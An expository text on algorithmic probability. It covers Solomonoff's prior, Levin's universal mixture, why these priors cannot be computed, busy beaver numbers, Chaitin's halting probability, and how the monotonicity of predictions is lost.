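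We can measure the union of any finite collection by discarding every string that has a shorter prefix in the collection and adding up the weights of the rest. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* defines the weight of a set of programs this way. A computer can discard the redundant strings as the collection grows.

```
when the run on input p has completed x:
    if p or a prefix of p is on the list for x
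        do nothing
    otherwise
        delete every string on the list that begins with p
        put p on the list
    estimate for x = sum of 2^(−|q|) over all q on the list
```

The estimate cannot fall when p replaces the deleted strings. Those strings all begin with p, and none is a prefix of another, so their intervals fit side by side inside the interval for p. Their combined weight is therefore at most 2^(−|p|), the weight that p adds. If the computer finds 101, 100 and 10 in that order, the estimate rises from 1/8 to 1/4 and stays at 1/4 when 10 replaces the other two.

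The limit is also unchanged. Every string that yields x begins with a minimal program for x, so its interval lies inside that program's interval, which M(x) already includes. A fair schedule eventually finds each minimal program, and until then it may find extensions that cover part of the program's interval. The list also keeps the computer from counting the same discovery repeatedly under schedules (a) and (c), which restart their programs at every stage.

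Levin's construction avoids the list by considering only inputs of one length. At stage t, the computer can take all 2^t inputs of t bits, count those on which the machine has written x, and divide by 2^t. No string is a prefix of a different string of the same length, so double counting is impossible. At stage 4 on the toy machine, 10 of the 16 four-bit inputs have produced an output that begins with 0. Of these inputs, four begin with 00, four with 10 and two with 110. The result, 10/16, equals the 5/8 in the table.

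Forking, as in schedule (d), needs neither the list nor the full set of inputs, because the computer tracks how many bits each branch has read. Each restart must reset the tallies to zero, and the results of the new pass replace those of the previous pass instead of adding to them. Every branch gets more steps in each pass than in the last, so the completed tallies never fall.

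## Building the same prior as a weighted mixture

The tally described so far adds up programs. The same prior also comes out of a construction that adds up hypotheses, where a hypothesis is any semimeasure ν. Put the hypotheses in a list ν_1, ν_2, ν_3, …, give the i-th a positive weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and take the weighted sum:

ξ(x) = w_1·ν_1(x) + w_2·ν_2(x) + w_3·ν_3(x) + …

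A Bayesian statistician combines rival theories in this way, with w_i as the initial degree of belief in ν_i. No term of the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w_i·ν_i(x) for every i and every x, which means ξ dominates every ν_i. The hard part is producing the list of hypotheses, because a computer can approximate ξ this way only if some program can generate them one after another.

### Why no program can list the computable measures

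The obvious hypotheses to include are the computable measures. A computer can't list them by testing every program and keeping those that compute a measure. It would have to check that each program halts with a value for every string, which would require solving the halting problem. It would also have to check that the values of x0 and x1 add up to exactly the value of x, for every one of the infinitely many strings x.

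No method can list exactly the computable measures, because such a list leads to a contradiction. The argument adapts a diagonal proof by Hutter. Suppose a program lists programs for all the computable measures and for nothing else, and let w_i = 2^(−i). Then the mixture ξ is also computable, because the terms after the n-th add up to at most 2^(−n), so a program can approximate ξ to any desired precision by adding up enough terms.

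We can build a sequence bit by bit. At each step, we calculate the probability ξ gives to the next bit being 0, to within 0.1. This probability is defined because the list includes the fair coin, so ξ(x) is never zero. We append 0 if the result is at most 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Each bit we append then has a probability of at most 0.6, so ξ gives the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6^n.

But a program prints this sequence, so the measure that gives all its prefixes probability 1 is computable and must be on the list, say in place k. ξ therefore gives every prefix a probability of at least 2^(−k). Once n is large enough, 0.6^n is smaller than 2^(−k), so the list cannot exist.

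### Levin's repair procedure

In his 1970 survey with Zvonkin, Levin solved this by enlarging the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list. The procedure takes every program and keeps only as much of its output as is compatible with a semimeasure, so it does not have to test which programs are suitable.

The computer can list all programs without checking them. It reads each program's output as a series of proposals of the form "the value of x is at least r", where r is a positive rational number, and skips any output that doesn't fit this format. It keeps a separate table of values for each program, with all values starting at 0.

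```
for each proposal "the value of x is at least r"
    if the current value of x is less than r
        copy the table, and raise x to r in the copy
        for each shorter prefix y of x, from the longest to the empty string
            if the value of y is less than the values of y0 and y1 together
                raise y to their sum
        if the value of the empty string is at most 1
            replace the table with the copy
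        otherwise
            discard the copy and freeze the table for good
```

The semimeasure ν_i assigns each string the limit of that string's values in the i-th program's table. Here is a program whose fifth proposal fails.

| Proposal | Empty string | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 001 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at least 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | accepted |
| 01 at least 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | accepted |
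| 001 at least 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | accepted, with 00 raised |
| 1 at least 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | accepted, with the empty string raised |
| 001 at least 1/2 | 5/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | rejected |

The third proposal is based on an example in Hay's *Universal Semimeasures* (2007). If the computer changed only the value of 001, then 001 would be more probable than its prefix 00, which still has the value 0. Raising 00 to 1/4 is the smallest change that restores the inequality. The string 0 can stay at 1/2, because 00 and 01 now have 1/4 each.

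No such adjustment can make the fifth proposal valid. Raising 001 to 1/2 requires raising 00 to 1/2, then 0 to 3/4 and the empty string to 5/4, which is more than the allowed 1. The computer therefore discards these values and keeps the table as it was after the fourth proposal, whatever the program prints later.

Gács proves a simpler case, in which the values of all strings must add up to at most 1. There the computer accepts a stage if the total is within the limit and otherwise keeps the old values. It does not need to raise the values of any prefixes, because a total that exceeds the limit at one stage will exceed it at every later stage.

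With the inequality for x, x0 and x1, however, a violation can disappear in the limit. Suppose a program's value at stage t is 1/2 − 2^(−t) for 0 and 1/2 − 2^(−t−1) for 00. The value for 00 is always larger, so the inequality fails at every stage, but both values tend to 1/2 and the limits satisfy it. A procedure that rejected such stages would leave the whole table at zero.

### What is on the list

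Every ν_i is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. The values in its table are rational and never decrease, and each version of the table satisfies the semimeasure inequalities, so the limits do too. If a program halts or loops silently, its table keeps its last values, which still define a semimeasure. A program that never prints a proposal yields the semimeasure that is 0 everywhere.

Every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν is also on the list. Some program prints all true statements of the form r < ν(x), and the computer reads them as proposals. These proposals never push a value in the table above ν, because each proposed value r is below ν(x), and if the computer raises a prefix y, the new value is the sum of the values of y0 and y1, which is at most ν(y0) + ν(y1) ≤ ν(y). The value of the empty string therefore stays at or below 1, so the table never freezes. The proposals for each x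 come arbitrarily close to ν(x), so the table converges to ν.

The list contains each semimeasure infinitely often, because infinitely many programs print the same proposals. It also contains every computable measure, but no program can pick these out. A mixture of only the computable measures would still dominate each of them, though its estimates might fall as well as rise.

### The mixture belongs to its own class

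With this list, ξ is a semimeasure, since the inequalities still hold after multiplying each ν_i by its weight and adding up. To estimate ξ(x), the computer dovetails again. At stage t it runs the repair procedure for t steps on each of the first t programs, and adds up the current values:

ξ_t(x) = w_1·ν_{1,t}(x) + … + w_t·ν_{t,t}(x),

where ν_{i,t}(x) is the value of x in the i-th table at stage t. The next stage has one more term, and none of the old terms is smaller, so the estimates never fall.

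They also converge to ξ(x), for the same reason that the tally converges to M(x). Finitely many terms supply all but a tiny part of the sum, and each of those terms converges. Hence ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including itself, since ξ is also on the list.

The log loss of ξ exceeds that of ν_i by at most log(1/w_i) bits, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the weights. With w_i = 2^(−i), the bound is a million bits for the millionth semimeasure on the list. With w_i = 1/(i(i+1)), weights that also add up to 1, it is about 40 bits. Hutter uses 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal prefix machine print i and halt. Nobody can compute these weights exactly, but rising estimates of them are enough, because the product of two rising non-negative estimates also rises.

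Hutter has also argued that the weights 2^(−K(i)) are the best choice because they dominate all other lower semicomputable weights. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) shows that this property does not distinguish one mixture from another, since every mixture of this kind can be written with weights that have it. Every such mixture can also be written with computable weights that add up to exactly 1. This is possible because the list contains mixtures of its own members, so weight can move from one entry to another without changing the mixture.

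### From a semimeasure to a machine

The mixture is defined without coin flips, but it is linked to them because every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν is the output distribution of some monotone machine fed coin flips. We assumed this fact when arguing for M's dominance. The proof divides up the machine's possible inputs.

As before, the coin-flip sequences that begin with a string p fill an interval of length 2^(−|p|). For each string x, the computer reserves a region R(x) made of such intervals, whose total length grows towards ν(x). The region of the empty string is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Stage s has three steps.

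1. Take the current table for ν and round every value down to a multiple of 2^(−s).
2. Go through the non-empty strings with positive values, from the shortest to the longest.
3. If the value of a string is greater than the length of its region, add fresh intervals of length 2^(−s) to make up the difference. For y0 or y1, these must come from the part of R(y) that is in neither R(y0) nor R(y1).

R(y) always has enough room for y0 and y1. The rounded values still satisfy the semimeasure inequality, so the value of y is at least the sum of the values of y0 and y1, and the computer extends R(y) to its full length for this stage before it reaches y0 and y1.

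The machine T carries out the same calculation while it reads its input. At stage s it has read s bits, which place its input in an interval of length 2^(−s). If that interval is in R(x), T extends its output to begin with x. It never has to erase anything, because the regions never shrink and R(y0) never overlaps R(y1). When T's input is coin flips, the probability that its output begins with x is the final length of R(x), which is ν(x). The only exception is the empty string, whose probability is always 1 on a machine but may be less under ν.

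Hay shows why the fresh intervals for a string must come from inputs on which the machine has so far written only a prefix of that string. Suppose, as in the table, that 0 has the value 1/2 and 01 has the value 1/4. The machine writes 0 on inputs that begin with 0, and continues to 01 on inputs that begin with 01. The value of 001 then rises to 1/4. The machine should write 001 on inputs that begin with 00, where it has so far written only 0. If it used inputs that begin with 10 instead, 001 would still get the correct probability of 1/4, but the probability of 0 would rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

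### Which priors are equivalent

A universal mixture ξ is a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with positive and lower semicomputable weights. ξ and M have long been known to agree up to constant factors, since each dominates the other. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter prove the stronger result that, apart from the value of the empty string, the universal mixtures and the priors of universal monotone machines are exactly the same set of functions.

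To write M as a mixture, sort the programs of the universal machine U by the emulator at the start. If r_i is the emulator for the machine T_i, and ν_i is the output distribution of T_i, then

M(x) = 2^(−|r_1|)·ν_1(x) + 2^(−|r_2|)·ν_2(x) + …

Conversely, given a mixture ξ, we can build a machine U whose prior is exactly ξ. We reserve input prefixes with a total weight of w_i for each ν_i, and U responds to any of these prefixes by running a machine for ν_i on the rest of the input. If we have only rising estimates of w_i, we reserve another prefix each time the estimate goes up.

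Sterkenburg found a gap in this second half. U has to be universal, but the machines built from the semimeasures may not include every machine. Two machines can have the same output distribution when only one is universal, and Sterkenburg proves that even M is the output distribution of some non-universal machine. One of the ν_i is the prior of a known universal machine V, so having U run V itself for that i fixes this. U can then emulate V, and through V every other machine.

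Averaging over all universal machines gives the prior of another universal machine. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that if a list of lower semicomputable semimeasures includes all the universal mixtures, then every weighted sum over the list is also a universal mixture. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights.

Dominance alone does not make a semimeasure a universal mixture. The prior of every universal machine loses some weight at every string, and Wood, Sunehag and Hutter use this to construct a counterexample. They take any dominating semimeasure, halve its values for all strings of two or more bits, and give the strings 0 and 1 exactly 1/2 each. The result still dominates everything, but it loses nothing at the empty string, so it cannot be a universal mixture. Young explains that a machine with this distribution always starts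 by writing a 0 or a 1, so it cannot emulate a machine that outputs nothing. The difference hardly matters for prediction, because halving the values adds at most one bit to the bound on the log loss.

Sterkenburg also replaces the fair coin with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, such as a coin that lands on 0 nine times out of ten. The universal machines, run on this input, have exactly the same class of priors as before, provided that none of a machine's emulators begins with a finite string that has probability zero under the measure. The proof again reserves regions of the input space, but their size is now their probability under the new measure instead of their length.

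Solomonoff justified the prior by the principle of indifference, because all inputs of the same length are equally probable, and by Occam's razor, because shorter inputs are more probable. With the biased coin, a program of twenty 0s has a probability of about 0.12 and a program of twenty 1s has a probability of 10^(−20), yet the class of priors is the same. Sterkenburg concludes that both justifications are weaker than they look, so far as they depend on the fair coin. A limited preference remains, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so no more than a thousand entries on the list can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. But the construction doesn't determine which entries these are.

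### Which classes contain a dominating member

Levin's enlarged class contains a semimeasure that dominates the whole class. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, examines which other classes have this property. He considers semimeasures and measures at four levels of computability: exactly computable with rational values, computable to any requested precision, lower semicomputable, and limit computable. Every lower semicomputable measure is also computable to any requested precision, which leaves seven distinct classes. For each ordered pair of classes, including each class paired with itself, Hutter asks whether some member of the first dominates every member of the second. This is true for 15 of the 49 pairs.

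| Can a member of this class dominate … | all computable measures or semimeasures? | all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | all limit computable measures or semimeasures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| computable measures or semimeasures | no | no | no |
| lower semicomputable semimeasures | yes | yes | no |
| limit computable measures or semimeasures | yes | yes | no |

Four results settle all 49 cases, because a semimeasure that dominates a class also dominates every smaller class inside it. Two of the results are positive:

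- Levin's mixture dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures.
- Solomonoff's rescaled version of it, which loses no weight, is a limit computable measure that dominates them too.

The two negative results were new. By the diagonal argument above, no computable semimeasure dominates all computable semimeasures. The argument also works for machines with a halting oracle, which compute exactly the limit computable functions, so no limit computable semimeasure dominates all limit computable semimeasures.

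The diagonal argument fails for lower semicomputable semimeasures because it needs to find a next bit to which ξ assigns a probability of no more than about 60%. Rising estimates of ξ(x0) and ξ(x1) don't show which of the two is smaller, since the one that is behind may still overtake the other. A program that followed the current estimates might later have to change a bit it had already chosen, and then all the bits after it. The resulting sequence is only limit computable, so the measure concentrated on it need not be on Levin's list.

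Measures do not have this protection, because rising estimates of a measure come with an error bound. To find the value of a string of length n to within 0.01, a computer can wait until its estimates for all strings of length n add up to more than 0.99. The true values add up to exactly 1, so none of the estimates can still be 0.01 too low. For a semimeasure, the total may stop at 0.9, and the computer has no way to determine whether the remaining 0.1 is lost or will still be added. If ξ lost no weight, it would be a measure and therefore computable, and the diagonal argument would show that it does not dominate all computable measures.

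## Why no one can tell how close an estimate is

The estimates M_t(x) rise to M(x), but they come without a margin of error. On the toy machine with the slow program 1111, the estimate for the string 0 stays at 5/8 from stage 4 to stage 100, then rises to 11/16. Someone who stopped after ninety unchanged stages, assuming the estimate had converged, would be 1/16 too low. Requiring more unchanged stages would give the right value on this machine, but no computable stopping rule guarantees every desired accuracy on a universal machine.

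### M is not computable

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg restates the argument as a conflict between requiring a predictor to learn every computable pattern and requiring it to be computable. Leike and Hutter apply the argument to M.

Suppose M were computable. The conditional probability M(xa)/M(x) would then be computable too, and a program could build a sequence z one bit at a time, always choosing a bit that M does not favour. After the first t − 1 bits, the program sets

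z_t = 0 if M gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1,

z_t = 1 otherwise.

The probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to at most 1, so the chosen bit never has a probability above 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities together gives

M(z_1…z_t) ≤ 2^(−t).

But a program prints z, so the measure that gives every prefix of z probability 1 is computable. M dominates this measure, so M(z_1…z_t) ≥ c for some fixed c > 0 and every t. The two inequalities contradict each other when t is large enough (at t = 21 if c is 2^(−20), for example), so M is not computable.

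A program that computes a probability only to within some margin can't always determine whether that probability is above 1/2. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem with a stricter definition of "computable", under which a program can decide whether M(x) > q for every rational q. Under the definition used so far, the program can compute the probability to within 0.1, as in the diagonal argument of the previous section. The bound is then 0.6^t, which also tends to zero.

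Ebtekar and colleagues remark that the universal mixture has no good computable approximation either, and a small change to the argument shows why. Suppose a computable function f with rational values were always within a factor of 10 of M. Build a sequence by always appending the bit for which f is smaller. M's value for that bit is at most 100 times its value for the other bit, so the bit's conditional probability is at most 100/101. After t bits, M of the sequence is at most (100/101)^t, which again falls below any positive constant. The same argument works for any other constant factor.

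### No program can say when to stop

No program can take a string x and a margin ε and output a stage T at which the error M(x) − M_T(x) is below ε. If one existed, we could compute M(x) to within any ε by running the tally to stage T and printing M_T(x), but M is not computable.

There is also no such program for a single string, such as the string 0. Suppose there were one, and let T(k) be the stage it outputs for the margin 2^(−k). We could then write another program that contains the number k and does the following.

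```
calculate T(k)
wait for T(k) steps
write 0
```

The instructions have a fixed length, say 200 bits. The number k adds about 2 log k bits, which is 17 bits for k = 300, so the whole program is 217 bits long. If the universal machine needs at least one step to emulate one step, the program has written nothing by stage T(300), but later it adds 2^(−217) to the estimate. The error at stage T(300) was therefore at least 2^(−217), far more than the supposed bound of 2^(−300). The argument works for every non-empty string.

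A correct stage exists for any single margin, and some program prints it, but no general method can find the stage from the margin.

### Why the bounds come from one side only

A margin of error requires an upper bound as well as a lower one. For a measure ν, the upper bound comes from the known total of 1, as in the previous section:

ν(x) ≤ 1 − Σ ν_t(y), over all strings y ≠ x of the same length as x.

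As t grows, the right-hand side falls to exactly ν(x), which is why every lower semicomputable measure is computable.

The inequality also holds for M, because its values for all strings of any given length add up to at most 1, but the right-hand side does not fall all the way to M(x). For the string 0 on the toy machine, the only other string of the same length is 1, so the upper bound is 1 − M_t(1).

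| Stage | Lower bound for M(0) | Upper bound for M(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 4–100 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| 101 onwards | 11/16 | 3/4 |

The last gap, 1/16, never closes. It is the weight of the silent loop 1110, and the computer could remove it only by establishing that 1110 will never write. In general, the permanent gap for strings of length n is the total weight of all inputs on which the machine writes fewer than n bits. No program can compute these gaps for a universal machine, because subtracting them from the upper bounds would make M computable.

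Trying to get rid of the loss by counting only programs that write forever makes the prior harder to approximate, since no finite run can confirm that a program will keep writing. Leike and Hutter prove that for certain universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable.

In a concrete version of their proof, a program p_n writes n + 1 ones and a zero. It then runs the n-th program on every possible input in turn and writes another 0 each time a run halts. So p_n writes forever exactly if the n-th program halts on every input. Apart from these programs, the universal machine treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. The string of n + 1 ones and a zero therefore has the same weight as the string of n + 1 zeros and a one, unless p_n writes forever, in which case it has 2^(−n−2) more. Estimates that converged to both weights could be used to determine in the limit, for every n, whether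 the n-th program halts on every input, which no program can do.

### Busy beavers

The error for x can fall below 2^(−k) only once the tally includes every minimal program for x of up to k bits, because a single missing program would leave the tally at least 2^(−k) too low. The computer therefore has to wait for the slowest of these programs.

The longest run among all halting programs of a given size is called a busy beaver number. Tibor Radó introduced these numbers in 1962 for Turing machines that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape of all 0s. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any such machine with n states takes before it halts. A machine with n states that is still running after S(n) steps will never halt, so a program that computed S would solve the halting problem. Busy beaver numbers also eventually exceed every computable function, because a short program can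 calculate a large number and then run for that many steps.

The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) = 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the machine that runs for that many steps in 1989. A modern computer can simulate it easily, but the proof was delayed by 35 years because of the machines that never halt. The proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, covers 181,385,789 machines, 13 of which needed individual arguments. One of the 13 runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an infinite loop.

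For six states there is only a lower bound. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page lists a machine, found in June 2025 by a contributor called mxdys, that halts after more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps.

Here 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). The expression starts on the right with a tower of slightly more than eight tens. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. The lower bound known in 2022 was tiny by comparison, but according to Quanta Magazine (2025), even that number has more decimal digits than there are atoms in the cosmos.

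This machine directly affects the estimates of M. The table of a six-state machine has 12 entries with 28 possibilities each, so it fits into about 58 bits. A program consisting of the table, a simulator, and an instruction to write 0 when the machine halts is fairly short and counts towards M(0). The estimate excludes its weight until the simulated machine halts.

On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list still had 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once. For some machines, deciding whether they halt is a hard problem in number theory. The difficulties get worse with more states. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 748-state machine halts if and only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are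 consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

### Chaitin's halting probability

The standard example of a number that a computer can approach only from below is Ω, Chaitin's halting probability. For a universal prefix machine it is the sum

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that halt.

Dovetailing produces a tally that rises to Ω, just as it does for M(x).

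The first n bits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. Let Ω_n be the number with just these bits, so that Ω lies between Ω_n and Ω_n + 2^(−n). The procedure in *Randomness* runs the tally until it reaches Ω_n. If a program of n bits or fewer halted after that, it would raise the tally to at least Ω_n + 2^(−n), which is more than Ω, so any such program still running then will never halt.

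Ω is a very compact record of which programs halt. Bédard compares it with a list that has one bit for each program, 1 if it halts and 0 if it doesn't. For all programs of up to 10 bits, the list is 2,047 bits long, while ten bits of Ω are enough.

The bits of Ω are also algorithmically random, which means that for some constant c and every n, the shortest program that prints the first n bits is longer than n − c bits. Given those n bits, a computer can find every output of a halting program of up to n bits, and then print a string that is not among them. If a program much shorter than n bits could print the first n bits of Ω, adding these steps to it would give a program of at most n bits that prints the string, which contradicts how the string was chosen.

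### The slowest possible convergence

Some numbers that can only be approached from below take longer to approach than others. Bienvenu and Shen (2011), in *Random semicomputable reals revisited*, make this comparison exact. Let a_1, a_2, … and b_1, b_2, … be computable sequences of rational numbers that rise to α and β. Then α converges at least as well as β if there is a computable function h such that

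α − a_{h(i)} ≤ β − b_i for every i.

Given any term of the sequence for β, a program can find a term of the sequence for α that is at least as close to α as the given term is to β. The choice of sequences makes no difference, because a program given a term of one sequence for α can compute another sequence for α until it passes that term.

This comparison is a little too fine. If α is not computable, 2α counts as strictly slower than α, although its binary digits are the same, shifted by one place. Solovay reducibility therefore allows a constant factor: α reduces to β if, for some computable h and some constant c,

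α − a_{h(i)} ≤ c·(β − b_i) for every i.

There are slowest numbers in this ordering. A lower semicomputable number is complete if every other lower semicomputable number reduces to it. Bienvenu and Shen give elementary proofs of results by Chaitin, Solovay and several others, which together show that three properties are equivalent for a lower semicomputable number between 0 and 1:

- The number is complete.
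- Its binary digits are algorithmically random.
- It is the halting probability of some universal prefix machine.

M(x) has all three properties for every non-empty string x. To see that it is complete, take any lower semicomputable α between 0 and 1, and let ν be the semimeasure that gives x and its prefixes the value α and all other strings 0. If r is the emulator for a machine with output distribution ν, then

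M(x) = 2^(−|r|)·α + the weight of the minimal programs for x that do not begin with r.

We can approximate both terms from below. Once the sum of the two estimates is within δ of M(x), the estimate of α is within 2^|r|·δ of α, so α reduces to M(x).

Bienvenu and Shen make the connection with busy beavers exact. They show that the limit of a computable rising sequence is random if and only if the sequence converges slowly in the following sense. For some constant c and every m, getting within 2^(−m) of the limit takes at least as many terms as the longest-running halting program of up to m − c bits takes steps. So the estimates of M(x) converge this slowly for every non-empty x and under every computable fair schedule.

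They also describe a game that allows mistakes. An observer watches the rising estimates and may announce at any time that the current one will never increase by more than some δ. If the announcement turns out to be wrong, the observer can make another, but the δs must sum to less than ε. The observer wins if one announcement remains true forever. Some program can win this game for every ε if and only if the limit is not random. Since M(x) is random, no program can win for every ε, even with unlimited attempts.

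### Forty bits of a halting probability

One can still prove the first few bits of Ω for a particular machine. The best example is Calude and Dinneen's 2007 calculation in *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers*. Their machine stores whole numbers in registers and has five instructions: compare two numbers and perhaps jump, copy, add, read input, and halt. Programs are written in an alphabet of 16 characters, each 4 bits long.

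Calude and Dinneen studied two versions of the machine, one that reads its data four bits at a time and one that reads single bits. They generated candidate programs of up to 80 bits for the four-bit version and ran each until it stopped or had executed 1,000 comparisons. They used automatic filters and manual inspection to identify the programs that loop. The halting programs gave a lower bound for Ω.

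The upper bound includes the unfinished programs that could still grow into halting ones. By Kraft's inequality, the halting extensions of an unfinished program together weigh no more than the program itself. The two bounds agree on the first 43 bits for the four-bit version, and a similar calculation gives 40 bits for the single-bit version. Both versions give a value of about 0.06275, of which 0.0625 comes from the one-character program that halts at once.

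The manual inspection is the least reliable step, and Calude and Dinneen acknowledge that it may contain errors for the longest programs. But they checked that the 43 bits would still be correct even if 5% of the long programs classified as non-halting did halt.

An earlier calculation gave more bits, but for a less suitable machine. In 2002 Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, settled the halting problem for all programs of up to 84 bits on another register machine. This gave them only 64 bits of the halting probability, Ω, because longer programs are so numerous that together they can still add a noticeable amount to it. In a 2009 comment on *Binary expansion of a Chaitin Omega number Omega_U* (Sloane, 2003), John Tromp objected that the machine is not universal, because each bit of data adds seven bits to a program's length. If he is right, a program from another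 machine can become seven times as long when emulated on this one, instead of growing by a constant number of bits, and the theorems about Ω need not apply to this number.

Determining any bit of Ω exactly requires proof that certain programs never halt, and such proofs are not always available. Chaitin showed that the standard axioms of set theory, provided they prove no false statements of arithmetic, determine only finitely many bits of Ω for any universal machine. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which they determine none.

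## From estimates to predictions: the monotone property is lost

The stage estimates have no known margin of error, but they never fall, so each one is a lower bound. Predictions lack this guarantee. The probability that the bit a follows the string x is M(xa)/M(x), and the obvious estimate at stage t is M_t(xa)/M_t(x). The numerator and denominator never fall, but the fraction does whenever the denominator grows by a larger factor than the numerator.

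The toy machine with the slow program 1111 is enough to show this. Suppose the first observed bit is 0.

| Stage | Estimate for 0 | for 00 | for 01 | Chance that 0 comes next | Chance that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 5–100 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 101 | 11/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 6/11 | 4/11 |
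| 102 onwards | 11/16 | 7/16 | 1/4 | 7/11 | 4/11 |

At step 101 the program 1111 writes its first 0. This adds 1/16 to the estimate for 0 but nothing yet to the estimate for 00, so the chance of a second 0 drops from 0.600 to 0.545. One step later the program writes another 0, and the chance rises to 0.636. The chance of a 1 instead drops from 0.400 to 0.364 at step 101 and stays there.

For 96 stages, then, one of the two predictions was too low and the other too high, and we cannot tell which was which from the estimates alone.

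### The ratio still converges

M(x) is greater than zero for every x, because some program copies its input to the output. Choose any δ between 0 and 1/2. Since both estimates converge, from some stage onwards each is within δ·M(x) of its limit. From then on,

M_t(xa)/M_t(x) ≥ M_t(xa)/M(x) ≥ M(xa)/M(x) − δ

and

M_t(xa)/M_t(x) ≤ M(xa)/((1 − δ)·M(x)) ≤ M(xa)/M(x) + 2δ.

The estimated prediction therefore stays within 2δ of the true one. We can make δ as small as we like, so the ratio converges and the predictions are limit computable. While M_t(x) is still zero, the program can print any number, such as 1/2.

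The permitted error is a fraction of M(x), which is usually tiny when x is long, so an estimate with a very small absolute error may still be useless as the denominator of a prediction. The values of M for all strings of 1,000 bits add up to at most 1, so fewer than one such string in a thousand has a value above 2^(−990). To predict the next bit after a typical string of this length, a computer therefore needs estimates accurate to nearly a thousand binary places.

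Sterkenburg points out that we also lose the guarantee that each value is at least as close to the truth as the one before. Rising estimates have this guarantee, but with limit computability, more computation can make the answer worse, as it did at step 101.

### No other method gives rising predictions

Dividing one estimate by the other is only one way to approximate a prediction, and another program might conceivably produce estimates that only rise or only fall.

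No program can produce falling estimates for every one of M's predictions. M(x) is the product of M's predictions for the successive bits of x, so multiplying such estimates would give falling estimates for M(x). Together with the rising estimates we already have, these would make M computable, which it is not.

The diagonal argument is harder to apply to rising estimates because it needs a bit with a low probability at every step. M's predictions for 0 and 1 may both be below 1/2, and in that case we can never confirm from rising estimates that either prediction will stay below 1/2.

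We can confirm from rising estimates that a probability is high, which is all Sterkenburg's proof requires. Suppose some program produces rising estimates of all of M's predictions. We can use it to build a sequence z as follows.

```
z = the empty string
repeat forever
    for s = 1, 2, 3, ...
        for t = 0 to s
            take the s-th estimate of the chance that 1 follows (z and then t ones)
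            if it is above 1/2
                append t ones and then a 0 to z
                go on to the next round
```

In words, the program waits until M favours 1, inserts a 0, and starts again.

Every round ends because the current z followed by 1s forever is a computable sequence, so M's prediction for the next 1 tends to 1 along it. After enough 1s the prediction is above 1/2, and the estimates eventually show this. The program therefore prints an infinite sequence z with infinitely many inserted 0s.

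When each 0 was inserted, an estimate of the chance of a 1 was already above 1/2. The estimates never fall, so the true chance of a 1 was also above 1/2, and M gave the inserted 0 a probability below 1/2. After k inserted 0s, M's value for the string so far is therefore less than 2^(−k). But z is computable, so by dominance M's value for every prefix of z stays above a fixed positive constant. This is a contradiction, so no program can approximate M's predictions from below.

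The same program also runs on the ordinary ratios, but then it proves nothing. A ratio above 1/2 may later drop below 1/2, so the program may insert a 0 where 1 is not the more likely next bit under M.

Leike and Hutter proved the result first, with a longer proof. They started from an earlier theorem about a sequence in which every bit at an even position repeats the bit before it. The probability M assigns to these repeated bits does not tend to 1, although the rule is trivial. The sequence is not computable, so this does not contradict M's success on computable sequences. Dominance gives M a guarantee relative to predictors for whole sequences, but the repetition rule covers only half the bits.

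If M's predictions had rising estimates, we could complete the rule by having ν use M's predictions at the odd positions and predict a repetition with certainty at the even ones. Then ν would be lower semicomputable, so M would dominate it. On the sequence in question, the predictions at the odd positions cancel, so the ratio M/ν is the product of M's predictions for the repeated bits. Dominance requires this product to stay above some positive constant. But infinitely many of its factors lie below a fixed number less than 1, so the product tends to zero.

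### Repairing the lost weight

Since M's predictions for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, they are not quite probabilities. Solomonoff's own repair, normalisation, rescales them at every string. It gives the empty string the value 1 and then sets

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

On the toy machine, the final values for 0 and 1 are 11/16 and 1/4, which add up to 15/16. Normalisation changes them to 11/15 and 4/15. It preserves the ratio between the two predictions and never lowers a value, so M_norm still dominates everything that M dominates.

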